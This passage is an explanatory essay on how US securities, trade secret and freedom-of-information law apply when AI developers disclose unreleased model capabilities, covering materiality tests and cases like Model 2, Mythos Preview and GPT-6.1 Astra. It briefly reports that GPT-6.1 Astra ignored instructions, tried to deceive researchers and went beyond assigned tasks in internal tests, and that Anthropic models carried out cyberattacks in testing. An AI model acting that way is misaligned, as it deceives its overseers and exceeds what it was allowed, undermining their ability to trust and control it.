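# Securities law, trade secrets and public-records law in the disclosure of unreleased AI capabilities

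## The companies, the information and the three bodies of law

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually know what a new model can do weeks or months before the public does. In the United States, three bodies of law affect how they handle that knowledge, and a single test result can fall under all three. Securities law governs what a company tells investors. Trade secret law lets a company act against those who take information it has kept confidential. Freedom-of-information law gives the public a right to see government records, including those that companies have submitted.

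Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows the kind of information at stake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published this 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose on 14 August 2026. The report describes an unreleased model, meaning one that its developer has trained and may be using internally but has not offered to the public. Anthropic called it "Model 2" and rated it slightly stronger overall than its flagship, Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff were using the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it.

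### Five kinds of information about one model

The report contained several kinds of information about Model 2, the simplest of which was test scores. On an internal test called CoBench, Model 2 got 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) put the index gain at about a month of ordinary progress and called the CoBench gain a big jump. A company that published only one of these results would therefore give a very different impression of the model depending on which it chose.

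The test and the method of drawing out the ability are a second kind of information. *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart that Sina's technology site republished, explains how CoBench works. Anthropic assembled 449 real problems from its own research and engineering. For each one, the model receives only the code, logs, internal messages and documents that existed at a point in the past, and must find the root cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff fully would score at least 85%. Readers need these details to make sense of the 62.8% figure. A competitor would also learn a good deal from them about how Anthropic measures research ability.

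Anthropic also judged whether it had reached a capability milestone, a defined level of ability that a model or a developer may reach. This milestone was AI progress at twice its pace before AI began to help. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached that point, but with less confidence than before, because its best internal tests were barely keeping up with the models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Test scores can't settle whether such a milestone has been reached. In an earlier internal survey about Mythos Preview, which Machine Heart also described, researchers put their own productivity gain at about fourfold on average, yet only one of 18 thought the model could directly replace a junior research scientist or engineer. Anthropic explained that people give the model the tasks that suit it, and that faster individual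 tasks don't speed up the whole research process by the same factor. The company both defines the milestone and judges whether it has been reached, and it had updated the definition since its previous risk report.

Anthropic also wrote, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally," and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release. A statement about plans can be true in August and out of date by October without anyone having lied. It also leaves the reasons open. Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be too specialized for outside customers, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors, and an investor would draw different conclusions from each of these reasons.

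The remaining kind of information is safety incidents. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, describes the largest incident by volume in the August report. The lapse lasted eleven months, and Machine Heart reports that about 50,000 people took part in the chats. A switch meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have raised an alarm. When Anthropic later scanned the saved traffic, it flagged 1,197 conversations, most of them from its own teams or from people it had assigned to attack the model. Reviewers read the other 62 and found no evidence of misuse that would clearly help an attacker. Anthropic left one further incident out of the public version entirely, citing public safety.

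These categories overlap. Earlier in the summer Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, so an incident notice revealed an unreleased model before the risk report did. Anthropic has since repeated, in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, that it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because those disclosures made it less certain.

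Anthropic publishes these reports under its own safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a section on redacting specified passages before publication. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting a passage: that it would increase the risk of misuse, or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." The second ground is close to the concerns of trade secret law, but neither ground refers to investors.

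### Which developers have public shareholders

A developer's duties depend heavily on whether its shares trade on a public market. Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have had public shareholders for many years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in 2026, before Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it was moving toward an initial public offering, or IPO (Associated Press, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It published its prospectus on 26 October, ahead of a Nasdaq listing (Revell, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. At the time of the Model 2 disclosure, Anthropic was still a private company but had announced that it intended to sell shares to the public.

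Several Chinese AI developers are listed in Hong Kong and are subject to that market's disclosure rules. Zhipu and MiniMax, which specialize in AI models, listed there in January 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, larger technology groups that also build models, are listed there too.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is at an earlier stage. On 8 June 2026 the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), that the company had filed preliminary paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The filing was a confidential draft of Form S-1, the registration statement for a public offering, which contains the prospectus. OpenAI announced the filing because it expected a leak, and said it had not decided on timing, Telecompaper reported in *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*.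 SEC staff review such drafts confidentially, and the company must publish its draft at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. As of December 2026, OpenAI still appears to be private. DeepSeek, created by a Chinese hedge fund, and the French developer Mistral have also grown on private money.

Ownership ties blur the line between listed and private companies. Jia notes in *The LLM Public Offering* that the cloud and chip companies that supply AI developers often own part of them too. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have both invested in Anthropic. An unreleased model at a private developer may therefore interest the shareholders of a listed company.

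### What a private company still owes its investors

Going public adds duties, but private companies are already subject to the main anti-fraud rule in US securities law, the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The rule covers the purchase or sale of any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange, so it applies when a private developer sells securities in a funding round and when its employees sell their shares. It bars false statements about important facts and half-truths, which are literally true but misleading because of what they leave out.

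The SEC has enforced this rule against a private company over claims about its technology. In 2018 it charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed, with raising more than $700 million from investors by exaggerating what its analyzer could do. Outsiders had little means of checking those claims, and the same is true of claims about a model that only its developer can run. A company can also break the rule by staying silent while it trades its own shares. In 2011 the SEC charged Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin treatments, with buying back stock from employees at a low price without telling them that outside investors had valued the company far higher. An AI developer that bought shares from staff while withholding a major finding could face a similar complaint, although its employees may well know about the finding already.

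A private company generally does not have to file the annual and quarterly reports that a listed company files, or a Form 8-K when certain events happen in between, though Congress made an exception for large private companies with very many shareholders. Jia points out that AI developers financed their growth almost entirely through venture capital and private placements, which kept them outside the public disclosure system. Their investors get whatever information they negotiate for, while the public gets what the companies choose to publish and whatever other laws require.

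Anthropic's August report doesn't fit neatly into any of these regimes, since it was a safety document that no securities form required. But 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, written for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, read the disclosure of a stronger unreleased model just before the IPO as a signal to the capital markets that Anthropic was still at the frontier. Prospective investors were then asking the company about competition from Chinese open models, its strained relations with the US government, and the fall in SpaceX's share price after listing. This reading is an inference about motive, and Anthropic had also published a risk report in February. The legal point doesn't depend on the inference, because investors read safety reports, and a misleading statement in one can mislead them as much as one in a prospectus.

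### What each body of law protects

Securities law protects investors' decisions. The SEC tries to make sure that people who buy and sell securities have honest information, and that insiders don't trade on what others can't know. It does not decide whether a company is a good investment or whether its models are safe. Jia explains that a Form S-1 must contain the items the form lists, plus any further material information needed to keep those items from misleading. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC's disclosure requirements did not specifically address modern AI risks when Jia wrote in early 2026, so a company with a result like Model 2's has to work from that general standard.

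Trade secret law protects a firm's investment in knowledge that is valuable because others don't have it. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court said the law aims to maintain standards of commercial ethics and encourage invention. An owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it. It can't sue a competitor who works out the same thing independently, and it loses protection once it publishes the information. The law gives the owner a right to keep the secret but no duty to do so. Anthropic was therefore free to reveal its CoBench scores, but it could sue a departing employee who took the 449 problems to a competitor.

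Freedom-of-information law protects the public's ability to see what its government knows and does. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request the records of a federal agency, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, including one for confidential business information. The Act does not cover Congress or records that only a company holds. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic asking for the logs of the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. Casar (2026) replied on 2 September that the company's answer was "insufficient" and that it had not released the logs. A member of the public could not use FOIA to get them from Anthropic. If Anthropic gave them to the Commerce Department, anyone could request them from the department, though it might withhold them under an exemption.

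Suppose a listed developer gets a result like the 62.8% on CoBench from an unreleased model. If the result is important to investors and the company speaks about its progress at all, securities law pushes it toward giving the number along with the caveats: the 85% bar, the smaller gain on the other index, and the fact that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic usually runs before an outside release. Trade secret law gives the company a reason to say as little as possible about the test, because it can't undo publication. Suppose a federal agency then asks for the complete results, including any problems, and a journalist files a FOIA request for them. Proposals for mandatory reporting of internal milestones, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their coauthors on the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), raise these questions because they would make such hand-overs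 routine.

To keep the file closed, the company would tell the agency that the contents are commercially valuable and that competitors would gain from them. A shareholder who later read that argument might ask why something so valuable never appeared in the company's filings. The company could reasonably answer that competitors want to know how it got its results, while investors want to know what the results were. Anthropic divided its material roughly this way in August, when it published the CoBench scores and a description of the test but kept the test internal. As a result, nobody outside the company can check the scores. The division is much harder to make for a milestone judgment, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of research, because the evidence an outsider would need to trust the conclusion is mostly information about how the company does its research.

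## Judging whether an unreleased capability is material to investors

A developer that learns something new about an unreleased model should first ask whether the finding is material. Materiality affects whether a careless statement about the model could count as fraud, and whether staff who know of the finding may trade. It doesn't by itself oblige the company to publish anything, since the duty to disclose is a separate question.

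### The legal test

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the definition in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a takeover dispute. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and wanted the rest. A TSC shareholder complained that the statement asking investors to approve the deal left out facts about National's control and about the price. The appeals court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder "might" consider those facts important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. Put another way, the fact must be likely to have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available. Nobody has to prove that a shareholder would have voted differently.

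Under the "total mix" standard, the importance of a fact depends on what investors already know. TSC's shareholders had already read that National owned 34% of the company and had put five people on its ten-member board. The Court therefore declined to treat it as obviously important that one of the five chaired the board and another chaired its executive committee. Similarly, a developer that has published a lot about a model can usually leave out one more score, unless that score contradicts the rest.

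An unreleased model is also hard to assess because nobody knows whether it will ever earn money. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where it also adopted the TSC standard for Rule 10b-5. Basic, a maker of industrial materials, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. It then accepted an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold earlier at lower prices sued. Basic argued that merger talks can't be material until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and said that judging an uncertain event means weighing the probability that it will happen against its magnitude for the company, in light of everything else the company does. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations.

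The Court took this balance from a 1968 appeals court decision about Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company. Its insiders had bought shares after a first drill hole in Ontario struck rich ore, before anyone knew the size of the deposit. An early evaluation result resembles that drill hole. The Court in Basic accepted that trading by insiders can indicate materiality, since it reflects what informed people thought the news was worth. It also gave weight to the SEC's view that a possible merger may matter to investors even if no merger follows, and the same reasoning would cover a model that never ships. The Court left open how to treat other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts, so applying the balance to AI models goes beyond the case, though it is a natural extension.

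A company can't assume that a result is immaterial just because it might be due to chance. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), shareholders sued a company that drew about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy and had failed to disclose reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but it lost 9–0 in the U.S. Supreme Court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. The justices noted that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and reasoned that investors may do so too, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives Inc. v. Siracusano* explains. They didn't require drug makers to disclose every complaint. A commentary on Mondaq quotes the opinion as saying that "something more is needed," which can come from "the source, content, and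 context of the reports."

Many accountants treat an error in the accounts as immaterial if it is smaller than 5%. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff accepted that figure only as a first step. They wrote that a smaller error could be material if it turned a loss into a profit, hid a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or concerned a small division that management had presented as important to future profits. Many large groups describe their AI units that way. The bulletin covers errors in financial statements, so it applies to a test score only by analogy. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that experts saw no reason to revise the bulletin after 25 years.

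As of May 2026, the SEC still had no AI-specific disclosure rules for issuers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide to company filings, *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). SEC chair Paul Atkins said in March that the usual reasonable-shareholder standard should apply to AI news as it does to other news, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* (2026). An advisory committee had asked the SEC in December 2025 for standard AI disclosures, but Atkins and two fellow commissioners were skeptical.

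### One finding at two companies

Suppose a company's internal tests show that an unreleased model can finish week-long software projects without help, and no rival sells anything like it. The company could be an AI developer that depends on its models, with annual revenue of $20 billion and a market value of $300 billion, or a conglomerate with revenue of $400 billion and a market value of $3 trillion. In either case, managers put the chance of release within a year at 60% and the added annual revenue, if they release it, at $4 billion. The expected added revenue is 0.6 × $4 billion, or $2.4 billion, which is 12% of the AI developer's revenue and 0.6% of the conglomerate's.

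The inputs are guesses, so it makes sense to vary them:

| Assumption | Chance of release | Revenue if released | Expected revenue | Share of model company's revenue | Share of conglomerate's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | $4 billion | $2.4 billion | 12% | 0.6% |
| Safety review will probably block release | 15% | $4 billion | $0.6 billion | 3% | 0.15% |
| Computing capacity for a quarter of demand | 60% | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | 3% | 0.15% |
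| Rival launches an equal model first | 60% | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | 6% | 0.3% |
| Model opens a far larger market | 60% | $50 billion | $30 billion | 150% | 7.5% |

Only the last case brings the conglomerate near the level at which most people would call the finding material on size alone. The model company is near that level in most of the cases.

The result is similar for market value. If investors pay $10 for each dollar of new annual revenue, the release is worth $40 billion and its expected value is $24 billion, or 8% of the model company's value and 0.8% of the conglomerate's. But if investors had already assumed a 40% chance of such a release, the finding raises the chance by only 20 points and is worth $8 billion, or under 3% of the model company's value. This adjustment for what investors already expect reflects the "total mix" of information, and it is easy to forget when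 the people doing the calculation work in a lab that is excited about the finding.

Multiplying probability by magnitude is a useful guide, but courts have never made it the test, partly because very different situations can give the same product. In the case where a safety review will probably block release, the model company has a 15% chance of gaining $40 billion, which gives a product of $6 billion. A 2% chance of losing the entire company gives the same product, but hardly any investor would treat the two alike.

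Netting gains against losses can also hide how large each one is. Suppose the same finding brings a 30% chance that the company must delay another product at a cost of $5 billion. The expected loss is $1.5 billion, which reduces the net effect to $0.9 billion, or 4.5% of revenue, just under the accountants' threshold. An investor would want to know about both the gain and the loss. In its bulletin, the SEC staff told companies to consider each error separately as well as all of them together, and the same approach makes sense here.

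There is no agreed figure at which the product of probability and magnitude becomes material. In a lawsuit, a jury will usually decide, and it will consider what managers wrote and did as well as their calculations. An estimate made after the share price has moved will convince few people, so a company does best to write its estimate down at the time, with a range for each input and the names of the researchers and finance staff who supplied them.

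### What raises or lowers materiality

The first question is whether the evaluation is reliable. If each of CoBench's 449 problems is scored as solved or unsolved, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is almost four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its small gain on the capabilities index is much weaker evidence. After Matrixx, though, statistical strength doesn't determine whether a result is material. A statistically solid score can be commercially trivial, and a handful of alarming transcripts can matter a great deal if experienced testers produced them and the company takes them seriously.

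Release plans affect both the probability and the magnitude of the event. A launch planned for next month is more likely to happen than one planned for next year, and it leaves rivals less time to catch up first. The evidence of probability that the Court listed in Basic has fairly obvious counterparts at an AI developer, such as board approval of a launch date, reservations of computing capacity and sales briefings for large customers. A company that has done these things will struggle to argue later that release was unlikely. Computing capacity also affects magnitude, because a company can't earn much from a model it can't afford to run for many customers.

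Legal and safety barriers make release less likely, but a barrier may itself be the material fact, especially if investors are counting on the product. Rivals' progress usually reduces the value of a finding, so a developer should consider whether its lead will last long enough to earn money from it. But a model can be valuable without being sold, as with Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily. If such a model speeds up development of the next one, an estimate based on the chance of release will miss most of its value.

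A modest technical result may also have large effects if it triggers a commitment. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in October 2025, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that a panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. An evaluation that supported the claim could therefore have affected contract rights regardless of the model's price. A developer's own safety policy can have a similar effect if it requires costly measures once a model reaches a certain capability, and Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research may be one such case.

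### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. This was the first time it had publicly judged one of its models too risky to release generally. About 40 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, got access for defensive security work. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, put the company's value at around $380 billion and its annual revenue rate at $30 billion. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed the model well ahead of its competitors.

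There is a strong case that the finding was material to someone who bought Anthropic shares privately in March, before the announcement. The company sold little besides its models and was reportedly preparing an IPO. Its conduct also showed that it regarded this model as exceptional, because it organized a consortium around the model and promised to cover the first $100 million of the participants' costs. That promise matters much more as evidence of what management thought than for its size, which was only a third of one percent of the company's annual revenue rate and well below any 5% rule.

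There are also arguments that the capability was not material. Anthropic had no date for general release. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that the company probably lacked the chips to serve the model at scale, whatever its safety concerns. Early estimates put the model's price at about five times that of its predecessor, Opus, which might have limited demand. The company was also growing so fast that even a large product could have little effect on its overall figures. Its revenue rate rose 58% in March alone, which implies an increase of about $11 billion from a base of about $19 billion. Compared with that growth, a few billion dollars of uncertain future sales could seem less significant.

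The finding was probably material, mainly because it revealed something about Anthropic's position against its rivals that a single quarter's sales would not show. The decision to withhold the model was equally important. Without knowing about it, an investor who heard about the capability would have expected revenue too soon, while someone who heard only about the restriction might have thought the project had failed. Both facts were public after 7 April, so any further test score was material only if it changed what investors already broadly knew.

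### GPT-6.1 Astra and its importance to Microsoft

OpenAI's shelved model is close to the reverse case. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests it reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

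This was very likely material to anyone buying OpenAI's own shares in the weeks before. OpenAI depends on its models for revenue and had already filed a draft prospectus confidentially, and the chance of an October launch had fallen from high to zero. The immediate loss of revenue may have been modest, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a new model to sell. The reason for the decision probably mattered more to investors than the delay, because if models that work more independently also deceive more, the next one could be held back for the same reason.

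Whether it was also material to Microsoft is harder to say. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reported that a restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with 27% of OpenAI, when Microsoft was worth more than $4 trillion. To take 1% off Microsoft's value through that stake alone, the shelving would have had to reduce OpenAI's value by nearly $150 billion, which a delay to one upgrade would hardly do.

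Microsoft earned net income of $36.63 billion on revenue of $92.28 billion from July to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Its OpenAI investments contributed a net gain of $207 million, less than 0.6% of that income. A year earlier, they produced a loss of $3.09 billion, equal to about 11% of that quarter's net income. So OpenAI as a whole can clearly matter to Microsoft's shareholders, even though one postponed model may not.

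OpenAI is also a large customer of Microsoft. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in that quarter. The article comes from an AI-assisted German news site, so the figure may be unreliable. If it is right, OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. A delay that cut those payments by 5% would cost Microsoft $500 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of its revenue. The payments would have to fall by 46% to reduce Microsoft's revenue by 5%.

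On these numbers, the shelving was probably not material to Microsoft. That could change if Microsoft had told investors that an important product depended on the October launch, or if it learned that the fault was likely to hold back OpenAI's models for years. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported a rise a month after the shelving, but this offers little help in judging materiality because the rise came on results in which Azure cloud revenue grew 48%. A fair test would compare Microsoft's shares with those of similar companies in the days around 28 September.

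### How share prices have reacted to capability news

The largest market reaction to AI capability news so far came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% and lost about $590 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors were worried about R1, a model from DeepSeek that seemed to come close to the best American systems at far lower cost. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and in December had published the low training cost of the model R1 was built on. The main change over the weekend before the fall was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its app climbed to the top of Apple's US download chart. Nvidia regained about 9% the next day. The episode shows that capability news can move prices a great deal, but also that the size of a move may be a poor measure of the news itself.

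Software companies' shares also fell after AI product announcements in early 2026. On 3 February Thomson Reuters fell about 16% and RELX, another owner of legal databases, about 14%. A few days earlier Anthropic had released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal and other office work. It released no new model with them, and software shares had already been falling for weeks. On 20 February the security companies CrowdStrike and Okta fell about 8% and 9% after Anthropic announced a tool for finding flaws in code. CrowdStrike mainly protects devices and Okta mainly manages logins, so investors seem to have been reacting more to a general fear of AI than to a direct competitor.

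The closest example involves Mythos itself. In late March, Fortune reported on unpublished blog posts about the model, found in a publicly accessible store of Anthropic's data. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell roughly 6% on 27 March. Investors were reacting to a capability that no customer could yet buy, though the wider market was also falling, with the Nasdaq down about 2%.

An event study tries to separate the leak's effect from the market's by subtracting the return predicted by the market's movement that day. If a security company's shares normally move 1.3 times as much as the index, a 2% fall in the index predicts a 2.6% fall in the shares. If the shares fell 6%, only the remaining 3.4 points could be due to the leak, and other news about the sector may explain some of those. The drop also measures what investors thought Mythos would do to security companies. Anthropic had no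 public share price, so an event study can't measure what the news was worth to its own shareholders.

Formal studies have concentrated on public launches. The economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang ranked US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by about 0.4% a day. This is better evidence than a sharp price move on a single afternoon, because it compares many companies at once. But the study concerns a product that anyone could try, and a private evaluation result gives investors much less information.

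News about the cost of AI can also move prices, but it often arrives with other news. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft's shares fell almost 4% in late trading on 29 October 2025 after the company revealed the scale of its OpenAI losses. Microsoft also told analysts in the same results that it would raise its capital spending again, so we can't tell from the price which of the two bothered investors more.

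Companies should give this record some weight, but not too much. The SEC staff called market reaction "too blunt an instrument" to settle materiality by itself, but told companies to take a significant reaction into account if they expected one. After the events of early 2026, a company that makes a similar finding can't easily say it expected no significant reaction.

### Whether benchmark gains are too abstract to matter

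One can reasonably argue that benchmark results almost never meet the legal standard. Investors care about profits, and nobody knows how much profit a point on CoBench is worth. Developers also run a great many tests, so a duty to treat each score as potentially material would produce the avalanche of trivia that the Court warned against in TSC. Gunderson Dettmer reported that Atkins made a similar point about AI disclosure in general, warning that a "morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate."

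The argument works well against most individual scores, but it doesn't justify treating all benchmarks as immaterial. The Court rejected similar blanket exclusions for merger talks and for small numbers of medical complaints, because they would leave out some information that investors plainly care about. Many companies also weaken the argument by promoting their own scores. A developer that puts benchmark charts at the top of its launch announcements and shows them to prospective investors will have trouble claiming that bad results on the same benchmarks are immaterial.

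A sensible practice is to presume that an isolated score is immaterial, then look at what the company did after seeing it. There is little reason to think a reasonable investor would care about a two-point gain that changes nobody's plans. But the same gain deserves a proper review if it leads the company to order more chips, bring a launch forward or change what it tells investors about next year's revenue. So does a poor result that leads it to cancel a launch.

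## Deciding whether to disclose, wait or stay silent

US securities law imposes no general duty on companies to disclose every material fact. The Supreme Court wrote in Basic, "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." A duty arises if an SEC form requires the information, if omitting it would make the company's statements misleading, if the company learns that an earlier statement was false when made, or if it sells securities.

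Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange also tell listed companies to release material news promptly, but a company can usually wait if it has a legitimate business reason and can keep the news confidential. The exchanges enforce these rules themselves, and shareholders generally can't sue over a breach.

### Omissions and half-truths

The leading case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a heavy type that was nearly 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations shipping body adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and Macquarie's shares fell 41%.

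An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Macquarie should have disclosed the cap under Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what company filings must contain. The justices held unanimously that a breach of Item 303 isn't enough for a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The investor must also identify a company statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still enforce Item 303.

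Suppose a listed developer gets results like Model 2's, and its next quarterly report doesn't mention unreleased models. Under Macquarie, investors couldn't sue over that silence alone, even if Item 303 called for disclosure. If the report instead said that the newest internal model had gained 1.5 points on the capabilities index but left out the 12.5-point gain on CoBench, investors could argue that the statement was a half-truth.

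Many cases will fall between these two. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the Court didn't explain what counts as a "statement made" or when a half-truth misleads. The Court also left open whether a pure omission could support a claim under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that cover fraudulent schemes. AI developers talk about their progress constantly, in launch posts, interviews and safety reports, so an investor looking for a misleading statement has far more statements to search than Moab did.

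### Opinions about what a model can do

Many statements about capability are opinions, such as Anthropic's conclusion in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. The main case on opinions involved Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes. It told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

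The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability*, an opinion counts as a misstatement only if the speaker doesn't hold it or supports it with untrue facts. An opinion can also mislead if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

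By the same reasoning, a developer that says it believes a model is safe to release implies that somebody has tested it properly. The statement could mislead if the main tests were unfinished, or if the company's own evaluation team had concluded the opposite. But the company wouldn't have to report every staff disagreement, since investors expect it to weigh conflicting evidence when forming an opinion.

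A later drug case, *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), shows how much this lets a company leave unsaid. Sanofi had expressed optimism about US approval of a multiple sclerosis drug without revealing that regulators had repeatedly criticized the design of its trials. The appeals court rejected the investors' claims, partly because sophisticated investors know that drug makers and regulators discuss such problems all the time. A developer that has received preliminary criticism from an outside evaluator could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker because investors are much less familiar with how AI evaluators work.

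### Statements that turn out wrong or go out of date

A company that discovers that one of its earlier statements was false when made must generally correct it, at least while investors may still be relying on it. Suppose a developer announces a record benchmark score and then finds that the test questions were in the model's training data. The score was misleading from the start, even if nobody knew.

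Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made but that later events have made inaccurate. The federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995) that Rule 10b-5 doesn't require updates, because judges must assess a statement against the facts at the time it was made. The appeals court in Philadelphia let a claim proceed in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told shareholders its target debt level and hadn't revised it while negotiating to buy the drinks company Snapple, a deal that would push its debt far higher. The appeals court in Boston has accepted a duty to update only for statements that are clearly about the future and that investors can be expected to keep relying on.

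Anthropic's statement that it did "not currently have plans" to release Model 2 described its intentions at the time. A flat promise never to release the model would be much easier to challenge if the company changed its mind. Since shareholders can often choose where to sue, a large developer should probably act as if the duty to update exists.

### The Texas Gulf Sulphur discovery

The closest precedent for an unreleased capability is *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), the mining case from which the Supreme Court took its test for uncertain events. In it, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered an ore discovery near Timmins, Ontario. In November 1963 Texas Gulf drilled a first hole where surveys had found rock that conducted electricity unusually well. Its chief geologist estimated by eye that the core held 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc over 599 feet. A chemical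 analysis in December gave similar figures and also found silver. Expert witnesses for the company later testified that they had never heard of a comparable first hole.

Texas Gulf didn't yet own the rest of the land it wanted, so its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other officers and directors. The team concealed the hole and deliberately drilled another where there was no ore. The company had bought most of the land by 27 March 1964 and resumed drilling four days later. The new holes also struck ore.

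Meanwhile, several people who knew about the first hole were buying shares. Before the discovery, they and the people they allegedly tipped off together owned 1,135 shares. By the end of March they owned 8,235, along with 12,300 calls, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. In February the company also granted stock options to 26 officers and employees. Some of the recipients knew about the hole, but the board did not.

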